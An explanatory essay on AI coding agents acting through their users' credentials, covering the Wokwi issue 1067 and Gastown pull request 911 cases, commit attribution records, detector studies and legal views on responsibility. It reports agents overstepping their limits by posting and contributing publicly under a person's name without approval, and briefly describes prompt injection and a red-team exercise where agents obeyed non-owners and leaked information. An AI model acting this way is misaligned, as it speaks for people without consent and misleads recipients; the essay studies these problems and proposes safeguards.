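# AI agents acting under a person's name: borrowed credentials, attributed statements and how to prevent them

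## How an agent comes to speak in a person's name

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions through tools and accounts, with little or no human review of each step. The most relevant kind here is the coding agent, which Willison (2026) describes as a system in which a language model writes code and tools then run or test it, in a loop. An agent needs access to other systems to do anything beyond its own machine, and the quickest way to provide it is to let the agent use the accounts of the person who started it (the account holder). Those systems record the agent's actions as the account holder's own, and the people who receive or rely on what the agent does (the recipients) mostly assume the account holder did it. One name for this is identity leakage, in which a person's credentials, signature and reputation pass to an automated system that then acts as that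 person.

### Wokwi issue 1067

In *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*, Nikola Balić describes how an agent came to speak in his name overnight. He was trying to run his own firmware for the ESP32-P4, a microcontroller, in Wokwi, a chip emulator. The stock hello_world example ran fine, but his firmware stalled in the bootloader, the code that runs first at power-up, at a line about the random-number generator. He gave the problem to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and left it running overnight in fully autonomous mode inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one).

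Codex got no further than Balić had. But it could use the command-line program for GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code and public bug lists, and that program used his credentials. The agent ran `gh issue create`, which opened issue number 1067 in Wokwi's public tracker under his username.

The bug report was decent. It gave the environment, the steps to reproduce the fault, serial logs from both the failing firmware and the working example, and a clear description of the problem. But Balić complains that he never approved it. When Uri Shaked, Wokwi's maintainer, asked whether he had figured the problem out, Balić explained that he had left Codex alone with the code and that it had ended up filing an issue "as it had access to gh cli". Shaked thanked him for explaining and added that Wokwi wanted to learn how people use it with coding agents. Wokwi's interest was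 real enough that it has an experimental server, described on its *MCP Support* page, through which agents can run its simulations. Balić, who has since closed the issue, thinks he got lucky, and he seems right that another maintainer might have marked the report as spam or banned his account.

The episode was less accidental than the title of Balić's post suggests. He had deliberately set the agent up to try things, test them and even escalate problems when it got stuck. He had not expected it to escalate a problem in somebody else's tracker under his name. Still, a junior engineer with the same brief might well have filed the same report, and it is hard to identify an instruction the agent broke.

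Balić's Wokwi post almost certainly dates from between 7 and 14 January 2026. Balić mentions a row over AI at Tailwind CSS, a web-design framework. PPC Land's *Tailwind CSS lays off 75% of engineering team as AI impacts revenue* dates the layoffs at the centre of that row to 6 January and the founder's public comment to 7 January. Balić's site seems to list posts from newest to oldest, and the Wokwi post appears between *The API is the Product*, of 14 January, and *Two AI Agents Walk Into a Room*, of 3 January.

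### Tokens, sessions and keys

GitHub's servers could not distinguish Balić from Codex. They received a credential, which is anything that proves to a computer system who a user is or what they are allowed to do, such as a password or a token.

Command-line tools mostly use bearer tokens. A bearer token is a string of characters that gives access to whoever presents it, with no check on who that is. The user logs in once through a browser, the service issues a token, and the tool stores it on the machine and attaches it to every later request. After the first login, the tool can make these requests without the user's involvement.

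Browsers do something similar with sessions, the periods during which a website treats a browser as logged in. After the person enters a password, and perhaps a code from a phone, the site gives the browser a small piece of data called a session cookie. The browser sends the cookie back with each request until the session expires. An agent that controls a logged-in browser therefore starts with the password and phone code checks already passed, however strong they were.

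Most tokens have a scope, the list of actions they permit. Scopes tend to be coarse. GitHub's command-line tool requests the `repo` scope by default, which allows reading and writing across the repositories the account can reach, as well as opening issues in a stranger's public project. Balić does not say what scope his token had, but the default would have been enough. A narrower scope might have stopped the agent. However, a scope lists kinds of action, such as creating issues, and the problem here was creating one in this particular case. A token cannot be set to allow only the issues that its owner would have thought worth the maintainer's time.

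A private key is a secret number with a matching public key, which anyone may know. The owner's software uses the private key to compute a result that only that key could have produced, and the other side checks the result against the public key. The software never sends the private key itself, so an eavesdropper on the connection learns nothing useful, which makes this method safer than a bearer token. It protects much less against a program on the owner's machine. Once the owner has unlocked the key, the program that holds it will commonly compute a result for any other program running under the same user, so an agent can use a key it has never read.

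### Who is connected, and who wrote this?

A login conflates authentication, authorization and authorship, which used to be safe to do. Authentication checks who is connected, authorization determines what that party may do, and authorship refers to who composed the words.

For issue 1067, GitHub's servers authenticated the request by looking up the credential, which belonged to Balić's account. They authorized it by checking that the account could open issues in Wokwi's tracker, which nearly any account can do on a public project. Nobody checked authorship. The page still showed Balić's username above the text, where readers look for the author, and Shaked addressed his follow-up question to Balić, who had written none of it.

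People could never be certain that an account's owner wrote the messages sent from it. Secretaries and press officers have long written in other people's names, and programs sent automatic notices well before language models existed. But a reader can ask a secretary about a letter, and somebody chose the wording of an automatic notice in advance. In Balić's case, a text specific enough to pass for a colleague's work went out before any human had read it.

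Companies face a version of this problem internally. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), which summarizes a survey made with the vendor Aembit, reports that 68% of organizations cannot clearly tell what AI agents did from what humans did. Aembit sells identity management for software, so it benefits from a high figure. But the problem has an ordinary cause. Some of these organizations let agents run under an employee's identity, which leaves their systems with only the employee's name to identify who acted.

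### Three things called a signature

The word "signature" causes a confusion of its own, because programmers, lawyers and open-source maintainers mean different things by it.

To a programmer, a digital signature is the output of a calculation. Signing software takes a message *m* and a private key *k* and computes *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*). Anyone who has the public key *K* can then run Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*), which in practice returns true only if *k* produced *s* for exactly that message, down to the character. A valid signature is therefore very good evidence that a person or program with access to the key signed these exact bytes, but it doesn't show whether the key's owner read them or knew they were being signed.

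In law, a signature is an act of assent. A typed name or a click can serve, so long as a person meant it as agreement. A programmer's digital signature is a cryptographic operation, which software can perform without anyone intending to agree to anything. It is hard to say whether a general instruction to an agent, such as "sort out my suppliers", contains enough intent to cover a particular contract, and cryptography cannot settle the question.

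Maintainers often also want a certification. Many projects ask contributors to end each code patch with a line that reads "Signed-off-by", followed by a name and an email address. In projects that use the Developer Certificate of Origin, such as the Linux kernel, contributors use this line to state that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The line is plain text, and Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, adds it for anyone who types `git commit -s`, while `git commit -S` makes a cryptographic signature instead. An agent can run either command. When it runs `git commit -s`, it vouches for the code's origin in the name of a person who may not know the code exists.

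To deal with part of this problem, the programmer simsong gave his agent its own GitHub account and digital signature, so that he could tell his code from the agent's (*How I've Solved My Agentic Identity Problem*). Issue 1067 had no cryptographic signature, contract or sign-off line, but the username alone was enough to attribute it to a person.

### Ambient authority

Balić traces the problem to treating all his tools alike. Codex could run the Wokwi simulator, load firmware onto a chip and post to GitHub. Each was a command it could execute, and nothing marked posting to GitHub as public speech.

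A program that a user starts can usually do whatever that user can, without asking permission for each action. Computer-security specialists call this ambient authority. On an ordinary desktop or server, the operating system tags every running program with the user's identity. When a program tries to open a file, the system checks whether that user may open it, but not which program made the request or why. The user may read the stored GitHub token, so any program the user starts can generally use it too, directly or through the GitHub tool. On phones, each app has to request access to the camera or the contacts separately. Coding agents do most of their work on the command line, where programs don't have to make such requests.

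People put up with this for decades because most programs do a narrow job. A text editor could in principle post to GitHub, but its developers didn't write it to do that. An agent writes its commands as it runs, so it might try anything the account can do. Espressif, which makes the ESP32 chips, tells developers in a workshop guide that an agent's tools determine what it can inspect and do, and advises them to require explicit approval for sensitive or destructive actions.

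The virtual machine protected Balić's real computer from whatever Codex might delete or break, but the credential was inside the virtual machine with the agent, and the connection to GitHub was open. A sandbox of this kind does not stop an agent from using the account holder's token to act in that person's name.

Balić distinguishes capability from authority, saying the agent was able to file the issue but should not have had the authority to speak as him. Technically, it had both, but it lacked his consent, and nothing in the setup let him give or withhold it. Businesses seem to run their agents in much the same way. Only 18% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey said they base an agent's access on the agent's own permissions; more often, access follows preset rules, a shared account or the permissions of the person who made the request. Nearly three-quarters agreed that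 agents often get more access than they need.

Codex was working on Balić's problem, but an agent can also end up working for someone else. This happens most simply through prompt injection, in which an agent reads text that someone has placed in its material and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. If the agent has ambient authority, whoever wrote that text can also act under the account holder's name. Direct requests can work too. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* reports on a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, file systems and a command shell. Some of the researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The eleven case studies include agents that complied with people who were not their owners and agents that disclosed sensitive information. Because the exercise was meant to find failures, it shows that they are possible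 but not how often they occur.

### What the agent inherits

The agent inherits access, signature and reputation, which differ most in how easily the account holder can take them back. Access is simple to take back because it ends when the account holder revokes the token. The account holder can also withdraw a signing key, but whatever the agent has already signed stays in other people's copies. There is no comparable procedure for reputation. Balić points out that people who search GitHub will find the issue and judge his technical competence by it.

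People may also think well of someone for work an agent did under his name. In *My AI Contributed to Open Source Without Telling Me*, kody-w (2026) describes learning that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had offered a code change under his name to an open-source project called Gastown. He found out when somebody got in touch to compliment him on it. Without that message, he writes, he might never have known, and his profile would have shown a contribution in the programming language Go that he never made. In a companion piece, *The Attribution Problem*, he says that the code was good, the disclosure was present and he isn't upset, but it bothers him that the action was invisible to him. A disclosure on the contribution can inform the project, but not the person whose name is on it. He says he doesn't know how many other developers have contributions they are unaware of, and two developers'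 accounts of their own experience aren't enough to tell.

There are three main views on whose name an agent should use. The first is that it may use the account holder's, because whoever lends a credential is responsible for what the agent does with it. Balić makes a related argument about code in another post, where he says liability will depend on who operates it rather than who wrote it. The second is that an agent should act under its own identity, with its own account and permissions, so that anyone can tell the agent from the person. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends this to companies, and simsong has put it into practice. The third is that agents may draft but only people may publish, so an agent speaks in nobody's name until a person has approved the words. After his night with Codex, Balić called this rule the most important fix. He also suggests bot accounts and better labelling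 by platforms.

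## What the record shows when an agent uses a person's credentials

Any rule about whose name an agent should use only works if people can tell afterwards who did what. Code is the best place to test whether they can, because programmers keep unusually full records. Git stores each saved change, called a commit, with names, dates and a message, and most open-source projects make their whole history public. Even so, the history can look the same whether a person or an agent did the work.

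### How a name gets onto a commit

When an agent runs `git commit` on a developer's laptop, Git records an author, meaning whoever wrote the change, and a committer, meaning whoever added it to the history. The two differ mainly when one person applies another's patch. Git takes both from the name and email address in the developer's settings, and kody-w points out that an agent on the same machine inherits those settings.

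Git doesn't check that the author and committer names are true. In *Signing commits*, Cupprum made a commit as someone called Robert, and GitHub displayed it as Robert's. Git takes the author's name from the settings of whoever runs it, so the author field is only as reliable as those settings.

An agent can also commit under its own name. *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (Tietze, 2026) gives a few lines of configuration that make Git record "Codex", with an OpenAI address, as the author. Tietze finds this useful for teams that let agents make many small commits and review them later. Unless the user sets this up, Codex commits under the user's own identity.

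The push then uploads the commit to GitHub. The stored token identifies an account, and GitHub checks that the account may write to the repository. It does not require the account to match the commit's author field, a requirement that would be impractical because developers routinely push commits that their colleagues wrote. A successful push is therefore good evidence that someone or something had a credential with write access, but poor evidence of who wrote the code.

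A cryptographic signature would have stopped Cupprum from passing as Robert, because he didn't have Robert's key. It does much less about an agent on Robert's own laptop. Developers can set Git to sign every commit automatically, and a helper program keeps the key unlocked so that they don't have to type a passphrase each time. The helper that comes with OpenSSH, the usual remote-login software, keeps a key available by default until the user removes it or the program stops. GnuPG, an older signing tool, has a helper that by default discards the passphrase after ten minutes without use, and after two hours in any case. An agent working overnight might therefore lose the use of a GnuPG key within hours but still be able to sign with an SSH key the next morning.

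Finally, GitHub looks for an account that has registered the commit's email address. If it finds one, it links the commit to that account, shows the account's name and picture, and counts the commit on the owner's public activity graph. If the signature matches a key that GitHub trusts for the account, it adds a "Verified" badge. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* presents the badge as a way to make people "confident that the changes come from a trusted source". That is fair if "source" means the key, but the badge doesn't show that the person pictured beside it made the changes.

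A missing badge is also hard to interpret. By default, GitHub puts no label on an unsigned commit. It flags one as "Unverified" only if the author or committer has turned on vigilant mode, which is presumably why Cupprum's imitation of Robert appeared with that flag. Vigilant mode also produces a "Partially verified" label when the signature is good but the author is not the committer. GitHub warns that the signature doesn't guarantee the author's consent in that case. When an agent inherits a developer's settings, the developer is both author and committer, so a signed commit gets the full badge even though the developer's consent is no more certain than in the partially verified case.

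The badge can also appear or disappear regardless of who wrote the commit. GitHub signs commits made through its website with its own key and marks them as verified, so an agent editing a file in a logged-in browser can get the badge without using the developer's key. But if a maintainer accepts a contribution with the "Rebase and merge" button, GitHub creates modified copies of the commits, which lose the badge because GitHub cannot sign them for the developer. Once GitHub has verified a commit, it keeps the badge even if the owner later revokes the key. This makes sense when an employee changes jobs, but it also means that a developer who wants to disown commits an agent signed with their key cannot remove the badge by revoking it.

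### Pull request 911

The contribution to Gastown that kody-w learned about from a compliment went through most of these steps. Gastown is Steve Yegge's program for running many coding agents at once. As kody-w (2026) describes in *Claude Code Can Fork, Branch, Write Go, Test, and Submit PRs*, Claude Code used GitHub's command-line tool to fork the project, which means copying it to kody-w's account. It then wrote 338 lines of Go across six files, adding colour themes for dark and light terminals and tests for the code that detects what kind of terminal the user has. It pushed the result with the credentials already on his machine and opened pull request 911, a request that the project accept the change. By his account, the project reviewed the code and merged it on 25 January 2026, and he found out weeks later.

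He dates the appearance of the fork to 26 January, a day after the merge, though the fork must have come first. A difference in time zones could explain this, but the story rests on his word. In his two posts on the mechanics and the attribution, he also doesn't say what he had asked Claude Code to do that day. It would help to know, because adding a dark mode to a stranger's project is an odd thing for an agent to do unprompted.

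The pull request disclosed the agent in its description, which included the words "Generated with Claude Code". An unofficial guide to the tool's settings by brewpirate lists those words as the default text for pull requests. So the disclosure probably came from Anthropic's default, and a user who had blanked that setting would have sent the same code without it. The author field, the list of contributors and the activity graph all credited kody-w instead. He doubts that many maintainers read descriptions closely, and thinks the project's trust rested partly on his profile, which shows a real person with real projects.

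A maintainer who did read the description would have learned that Claude Code produced the code, but not that kody-w had never seen it. "Generated with Claude Code" is also true of a change that a developer has spent a week directing and checking, and most maintainers would probably assume that kind of involvement when the request comes from a person's account.

kody-w would like Git to have a recognized "Generated-By" field, and GitHub to mark contributions made without the account owner's involvement. He also wants agents to keep a readable log of everything they do outside the user's machine. Of the three, only the log would have told him about pull request 911.

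A Gastown user had a similar surprise a few weeks later. The blog post *now you're footgunning with gas!* (2026) describes how the developer woke to a polite note from a colleague about a batch of branches that had apparently arrived under the developer's name in the main repository of Mesa, an open-source graphics library. The colleague wondered whether someone had hacked the account. Nobody had, and the branches were the developer's own work in progress, which was supposed to stay on a local machine. The question was sensible because an agent using a person's token can leave the same entries as a thief who stole it.

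### A project in which agents made every commit

Records are usually the only evidence of who did a piece of work, so it is hard to measure how often they credit a person with an agent's work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusual project in which it is known who did the work. Agents translated the proof of a theorem underlying MIP*=RE, a result in quantum complexity theory, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They wrote all 126,367 lines of the final library and, according to the paper, every commit in the repository. The humans set objectives, settled disagreements with the published proof and audited the result.

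The team then checked the Git records for the project's 2,778 commits, made between March and June 2026. Git attributed 2,314 of them (83.3%) to human accounts and the other 464 to accounts named after agents. Of the commits under human accounts, 324 had a line naming an agent as co-author. Together with the 464, that makes 788 commits (28.4%) with some sign of an agent. The remaining 1,990 had none.

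Lu and colleagues attribute this to default settings. In the early months, agents ran in terminals on the researchers' own machines, inherited the Git credentials they found there and made commits without a co-author line. The team configured bot accounts and co-author lines only later. Nothing suggests that anyone wanted to hide the agents, since the paper is about what agents can do and the researchers published the audit themselves.

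Anyone counting the marks in this repository would conclude that people had made nearly three-quarters of the commits, when they had made none. The proportion will differ in other projects, and here it depended heavily on when the team changed its settings. The human names do mean something, since those people were directing the work. But the example shows how wrong the record can be even when everyone involved is open about using agents.

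Codex's work was even harder to identify. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied 6,774 agent pull requests that popular open-source projects had merged, including 2,834 from Codex. Codex's commits appeared under the developer's GitHub login and fewer than 2% carried any marker, so they had to leave Codex out when they measured how much of the work in each pull request came from agents. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the 2% figure describes Codex as it was then.

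Codex left traces mainly in branch names rather than commits. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports a GitHub search from October 2025 that found about 2.1 million matches for branch names beginning with "codex/", against 305 for commits with Codex's email address. Claude Code showed the reverse pattern, with about 2.7 million matches for commits with Anthropic's address and about 20,700 for "claude/" branches. A researcher who looked only at commits would have thought that hardly anyone used Codex. Branch names are also fragile evidence, because Git doesn't store them in commits, and someone who copies a project's main history won't see which branch a change came from.

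### The co-author line

The most common mark tools leave on a commit is a co-author trailer, a line at the end of the commit message that reads "Co-authored-by:" followed by a name and an email address. GitHub shows the co-author next to the author. The trailer is plain text that anyone can add, change or delete, as is the sign-off line, which has a separate legal purpose.

Whether the line appears depends on the tool, its version and the user's settings. Claude Code adds it by default and names the model that did the work, according to a guide by VelvetShark updated in November 2026. The guide mainly explains how to turn the line off, which takes one setting. It suggests several reasons to do so, including an employer's rules and not wanting an AI to show up in one's contribution graph.

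Codex's default is less clear. Vaughan (2026) reports that Codex has added a co-author line by default since a change made on 17 February 2026. He calls the mechanism prompt-based, which suggests that the model is instructed to write the line and could omit it. But according to OpenAI's undated *Sample Configuration*, the setting takes effect only if the user has enabled a separate feature for Git commits. The two sources may describe different versions. OpenAI's file also shows how to replace the default co-author, with "Jane Doe" as the example, so a user could have an agent's work credited to two people without the agent being named.

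heise online's *WTF* reports that Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor, began naming GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, as co-author whenever one of its features had contributed to a change, even if it had only completed a line the developer was typing. Users complained that nobody had told them. Some deleted the credit from their commit messages but found it there again after publishing. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that the default for this credit changed in three consecutive releases, and that Cursor, another code editor with an agent, also lets users and administrators turn its credit off.

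With a setting like Microsoft's, the "co-authored" line can overstate an agent's part as well as leave it out. The same words may describe one line of code that an agent completed or a whole feature that it wrote unattended. kody-w objects to the term "co-authored" because it implies that two parties worked together, when he had done nothing. Changing defaults also make trends hard to interpret. If the number of marked commits doubles in a month, agents may be doing more work, or an update may have changed the default.

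### Can software recognize an agent's work without the marks?

Marks are easy to lose, but an agent might still be identifiable by its style. Horikawa and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established open-source projects. They used existing marks to identify commits by five agents, including Claude Code and Copilot. They then removed the marks and trained several detectors to distinguish these commits from ones that never had marks, testing each detector on projects that were not in its training data.

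Their best detector had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.859, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Using the detector in practice means choosing a score above which a commit is labelled an agent's, and precision and recall then matter more than AUC. Precision is the share of flagged commits that really are an agent's, and recall is the share of the agent's commits that the detector flags. The detector's precision was 0.332 and its recall 0.497, in a test set where agents had made 5.9% of the commits.

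In 1,000 commits with the same mix, agents would have made 59 and people 941. With a recall of 0.497, the detector would catch about 29 of the 59. With a precision of 0.332, those 29 would be only a third of the commits it flags, which would total about 88.

| | Agent commits | Human commits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 29 | 59 | 88 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 882 | 912 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

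The detector mislabels 59 human commits as agent commits and misses 30 agent commits. Those 59 errors are only 6% of the human commits, but they outnumber the agent commits it correctly identifies by about two to one. It classifies 911 of the 1,000 commits correctly, fewer than the 941 that a program would get right by labeling every commit human.

A stricter threshold doesn't make the idea work. Horikawa and colleagues used a second detector and looked at only the 1% of commits with the highest scores, which would be ten commits in this example. About three of those ten would be an agent's.

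The detectors rely largely on how much agents write. In a typical project, Claude Code's median commit message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for people working on the same code. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits only with human ones of similar size, from the same project and month, the best detector's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Without Claude Code commits in its training data, its AUC was 0.524, barely better than guessing. A user could probably evade the detector by asking for short messages. People's own commit messages have also been getting longer.

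The labels are also uncertain, because "human" in this study means that a commit had no recognized mark, and the MIP*=RE repository shows how many agent commits can fit that description. The researchers left out Codex because their rules couldn't identify its commits, so any unmarked Codex work in these projects would have counted as human. Some of the 59 false alarms may therefore be correct. Horikawa and colleagues say they don't know which way such errors skew their results, and recommend treating counts of marked commits as a minimum for agent activity.

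For a project maintainer, a precision of one in three is too low to accuse anybody. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent's mark on any commit. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed his comment. The contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. The researchers concluded that the evidence couldn't settle it. They recommend that tools record an agent's part when it makes the commit, since nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. (Whether readers would judge the work differently if they knew is a separate matter.)

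### Email, chat and the browser

Other channels leave less evidence than Git does. Most large email providers sign outgoing mail under a standard called DKIM. The provider's server signs the text and some of the headers, including the "From" address, with a private key for the sending domain, such as gmail.com. The receiving server checks the signature using the matching public key from the domain's public records. A valid signature shows that the domain's owner took responsibility for the message and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. It doesn't show who wrote the message, because the provider signs whatever the logged-in account sends. An email the account holder wrote and one an agent sent through the provider's programming interface are signed with the same key.

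Email has a rough equivalent of Git's two fields. The standard for message headers distinguishes "From", the author, from "Sender", the party that transmitted the message, and gives the example of a secretary who sends a letter for someone else. An agent with its own mailbox could appear as the sender in the same way, but an agent that uses the account holder's mailbox has no separate address to put in that field.

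In Slack, the workplace chat service, the result depends on the type of token. A bot token belongs to an app, and messages sent with it appear under the app's name with a label that reads "APP". A user token lets software act for the person who authorized it, and its messages appear under that person's name and picture. The agent and its wording may be identical in both cases. Colleagues see a bot or a co-worker according to which token somebody pasted into the agent's settings, perhaps months earlier. (Tokens that name both the person and the agent are also possible, and belong with the case for giving agents their own identity.)

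An agent that controls a logged-in browser may leave the least evidence. The website receives the person's session cookie, usually from the person's own computer and internet address. Web standards include a flag, `navigator.webdriver`, that a browser can use to tell a page it is under automated control. But the browser has to set the flag, and an agent can work through an extension in an ordinary window without triggering it. A site that checks typing speed may detect an agent that types faster than a person could. Otherwise, when an agent accepts a supplier's terms, the supplier's records show that the customer clicked "Accept", with no equivalent of a commit message where a tool could add a co-author.

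## The view that whoever lends the credential answers for the statement

On one view, whoever lets an agent use their account is responsible for any statement made through it, whether or not they read it first. A supplier whose records show that a customer clicked "Accept" would therefore not need to investigate further.

The best argument for this view is that a recipient, such as a supplier or a maintainer, can usually establish which account a message came from, but not whether a person or an agent wrote it. Most of the agents' commits on the MIP*=RE proof looked like human work, even though the researchers had nothing to hide. If "my agent did it" were a good excuse, people who had never used an agent could give it too, and the recipient would have little chance of proving them wrong.

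The account holder chose to lend the account, wrote the instructions and could have kept the token off the machine. Legal economists would call this person the cheapest cost avoider, the party who can prevent a harm with the least effort, and would usually make that party pay for the harm. The company that makes the agent can sometimes prevent it with even less effort, by changing one default setting that a million users would otherwise each have to find. But that is mostly a reason to let account holders claim against the company afterwards. It is hard to see why the recipient should have to work out which of them was at fault.

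A simple rule also gives account holders a reason to monitor their agents. If they could avoid responsibility by showing that they hadn't known what their agents were doing, those who never checked would have the best defence.

"Answer for" can mean different things, though. A customer may have to pay for goods that an agent ordered, but that doesn't mean she chose them, let alone that she holds the opinions an agent posted from her account. These arguments concern who should bear a loss, and they give much less support to the claim that the account holder said anything.

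### A statute about ordering computers

American lawmakers dealt with a version of this problem long before language models. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has enacted in some form. Its main purpose was to stop courts from rejecting contracts and signatures merely because they were electronic, but the drafters also had to decide how to treat transactions that machines made without human review.

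The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program, or other automated means, that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without an individual's review. That describes Codex running unattended overnight fairly well. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program and a person can also form one. In the official comments, the drafters reject the objection that nobody intended the contract, because they find the intention in how people programmed and used the machine.

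Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is "attributable to a person if it was the act of the person", and any kind of evidence can show that it was. The drafters give three examples of purchase orders that are attributable to a person. In the first, the person types their own name on an emailed order. In the second, an authorized employee types it for them. In the third, the person's computer issues an order bearing their name because they programmed it to buy goods when inventory falls within certain limits. The drafters wanted to make sure that nobody would ascribe such a record to the machine.

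They reasoned that an electronic agent is a tool with no will of its own, and that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. But they wrote that programs might appear within the Act's useful life "with the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically", learning from experience and devising new instructions for themselves. In that case, courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognize the new abilities.

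That is of limited help, because the drafters didn't indicate how a court should rule. The inventory computer follows choices its owner made in advance, whereas an agent told to "sort out my suppliers" picks the supplier, the quantity and the wording itself. A court could decide that the agent is no longer the kind of tool the drafters had in mind, or that it is a better tool of the same kind. The second reading seems more likely, since the definition depends on the lack of human review and not on how predictable the program is.

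### Where the Act stops

The Act produces most of the results this view would, without quite adopting it. Under Section 9, attribution depends on whether the record was the person's act, and lending a credential doesn't settle that. The drafters deliberately gave security procedures no special legal force. A correct password or a valid digital signature is evidence, sometimes very strong, but the account holder may rebut it by showing forgery or another invalidating cause.

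The Act also covers only transactions, meaning dealings between two or more people in business, commercial or governmental affairs, and its drafters expressly left out one-sided acts. It applies only to parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though conduct can be enough to show that agreement. An order to a supplier clearly qualifies, but a restaurant review, a political post and most other things an agent might publish in somebody's name probably don't.

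The drafters also point out that a person may use a private key only to get into a system, without intending to sign anything. When an agent pushes code to GitHub with a developer's SSH key, the key only opens the connection. The inventory computer example suggests that people can form the intent to sign in advance, by programming a machine to put their name on orders. It is much more doubtful that a developer forms that intent by leaving a key unlocked on a laptop.

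Section 10 protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, for instance by typing 1,000 instead of 100. If the agent offered no chance to correct the error, the individual can cancel, provided they give prompt notice, return what they received and haven't benefited from it. A person whose own agent makes an error has no matching right. The drafters call that a system error and leave it largely to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

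Under that law, a party who alone made a mistake can usually get out of a contract only in narrow circumstances, such as when the other side had reason to know of the mistake. A furniture company that receives an order for 10,000 chairs from a firm of five people might well be unable to enforce it. But if the firm's agent ordered twelve chairs when the firm needed ten, the firm would almost certainly have to pay for twelve. So the person who runs the agent bears more of the risk than the person who deals with it, which is consistent with the view.

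### Names that software adds

An English judge has held that a person can sign with a name that software added. *Neocleous v Rees* (2019) concerned the sale of a small plot beside Lake Windermere for £175,000. English law requires a signed document for a sale of land, and the lawyers had agreed this sale by email. Microsoft Outlook had automatically added the name of Rees's solicitor to the end of the crucial message, with his job title and contact details, as it did to all his emails.

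The judge found that the solicitor had signed. Someone had deliberately set up the footer, and the solicitor knew it would appear. He had also written "Many thanks" just above it, as people do before a signature. The recipient could not tell whether he had typed the name or the software had added it.

This last reason also supports holding account holders responsible for their agents. But the solicitor adopted only his name in advance. He wrote the email himself and pressed "send", whereas an account holder may never have seen the agent's message. In an earlier English case, *Mehta v J Pereira Fernandes* (2006), the judge refused to treat an email address in a message's header as a signature when the email system had inserted it automatically. According to the drafters of the 1999 Act, American courts had split in a similar way over fax letterheads, depending on whether the sender had meant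 the letterhead to authenticate the fax. A GitHub username is closer to the email header than to the solicitor's footer, because the site displays it above a post whatever the user writes.

Some institutions accept certifications only from humans. The Linux kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids agents to add "Signed-off-by" lines, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify a patch's origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the tool.

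The kernel developers make one person answer for the patch, as the view recommends. They do this by telling the agent not to sign off and the developer to read the code, rather than by treating an agent's sign-off as the developer's. Git can't enforce these instructions, but a developer who lets an agent sign off anyway breaks the project's rule. The sign-off is then a false certification, even if it is fair to blame the developer for it.

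### When the agent does something else

An account holder trying to avoid responsibility will probably argue that the agent exceeded its instructions, that someone hijacked it or that nobody could have predicted what it did. Courts have heard similar excuses about employees for centuries and deal with them through agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another (the principal).

A court would first look for actual authority. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, under which this authority covers what the principal asked for or implied, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Vague instructions therefore give an agent a lot of authority. Someone who tells an agent to get a program working by whatever means will have trouble showing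 that it exceeded its instructions when it asked strangers for help.

An explicit ban on public posts would remove actual authority to make them. But the recipient never saw the ban, and the law has long protected such outsiders through apparent authority. If the principal's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that an employee had authority, the principal is bound even if the employee broke a private instruction. For example, a shop owner who puts someone behind the till can't refuse to honor a sale because they had privately told that person not to make it.

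The doctrine of apparent authority fits borrowed accounts awkwardly, because recipients believe they are dealing with the account holder rather than an authorized agent. A related rule in American law, estoppel, may fit better. Roughly, it makes people liable if they carelessly let others believe that a transaction was theirs, or knew of the belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The other party must also have reasonably relied on the belief and lost something as a result. Under this rule, an account holder who corrects the belief quickly may not be liable.

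Ratification means adopting an agent's act after it has happened. A person who learns that an agent has ordered a printer and then uses the printer has ratified the order, whatever the agent's instructions were. Ratification requires knowing the important facts, so kody-w couldn't have ratified pull request 911 during the weeks when he didn't know it existed.

All of this treats the software as an employee, but the *Restatement*, as Wu quotes it, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". That is worse for the account holder, who could argue that an employee exceeded their authority but can't argue that about a tool. The examples in the 1999 Act show the same difference. The employee who types the boss's name has to act "pursuant to authority", whereas the computer example mentions only programming. If courts take the word "tool" literally, the objection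 that an agent went beyond its instructions may have very little legal force.

Hijacking is the most serious objection. Nobody thinks a forged signature binds the person it names. Prompt injection resembles forgery because a stranger decides what happens, but the stranger acts through an agent that the account holder started and equipped. If the account holder let an agent with full access read untrusted web pages, and an innocent recipient relied on the resulting message, there is a decent argument that the account holder should bear the loss. That argument fails when the recipient planted the instruction. For example, a seller that hides instructions on its page for agents to buy the most expensive model can hardly claim that the resulting order misled it.

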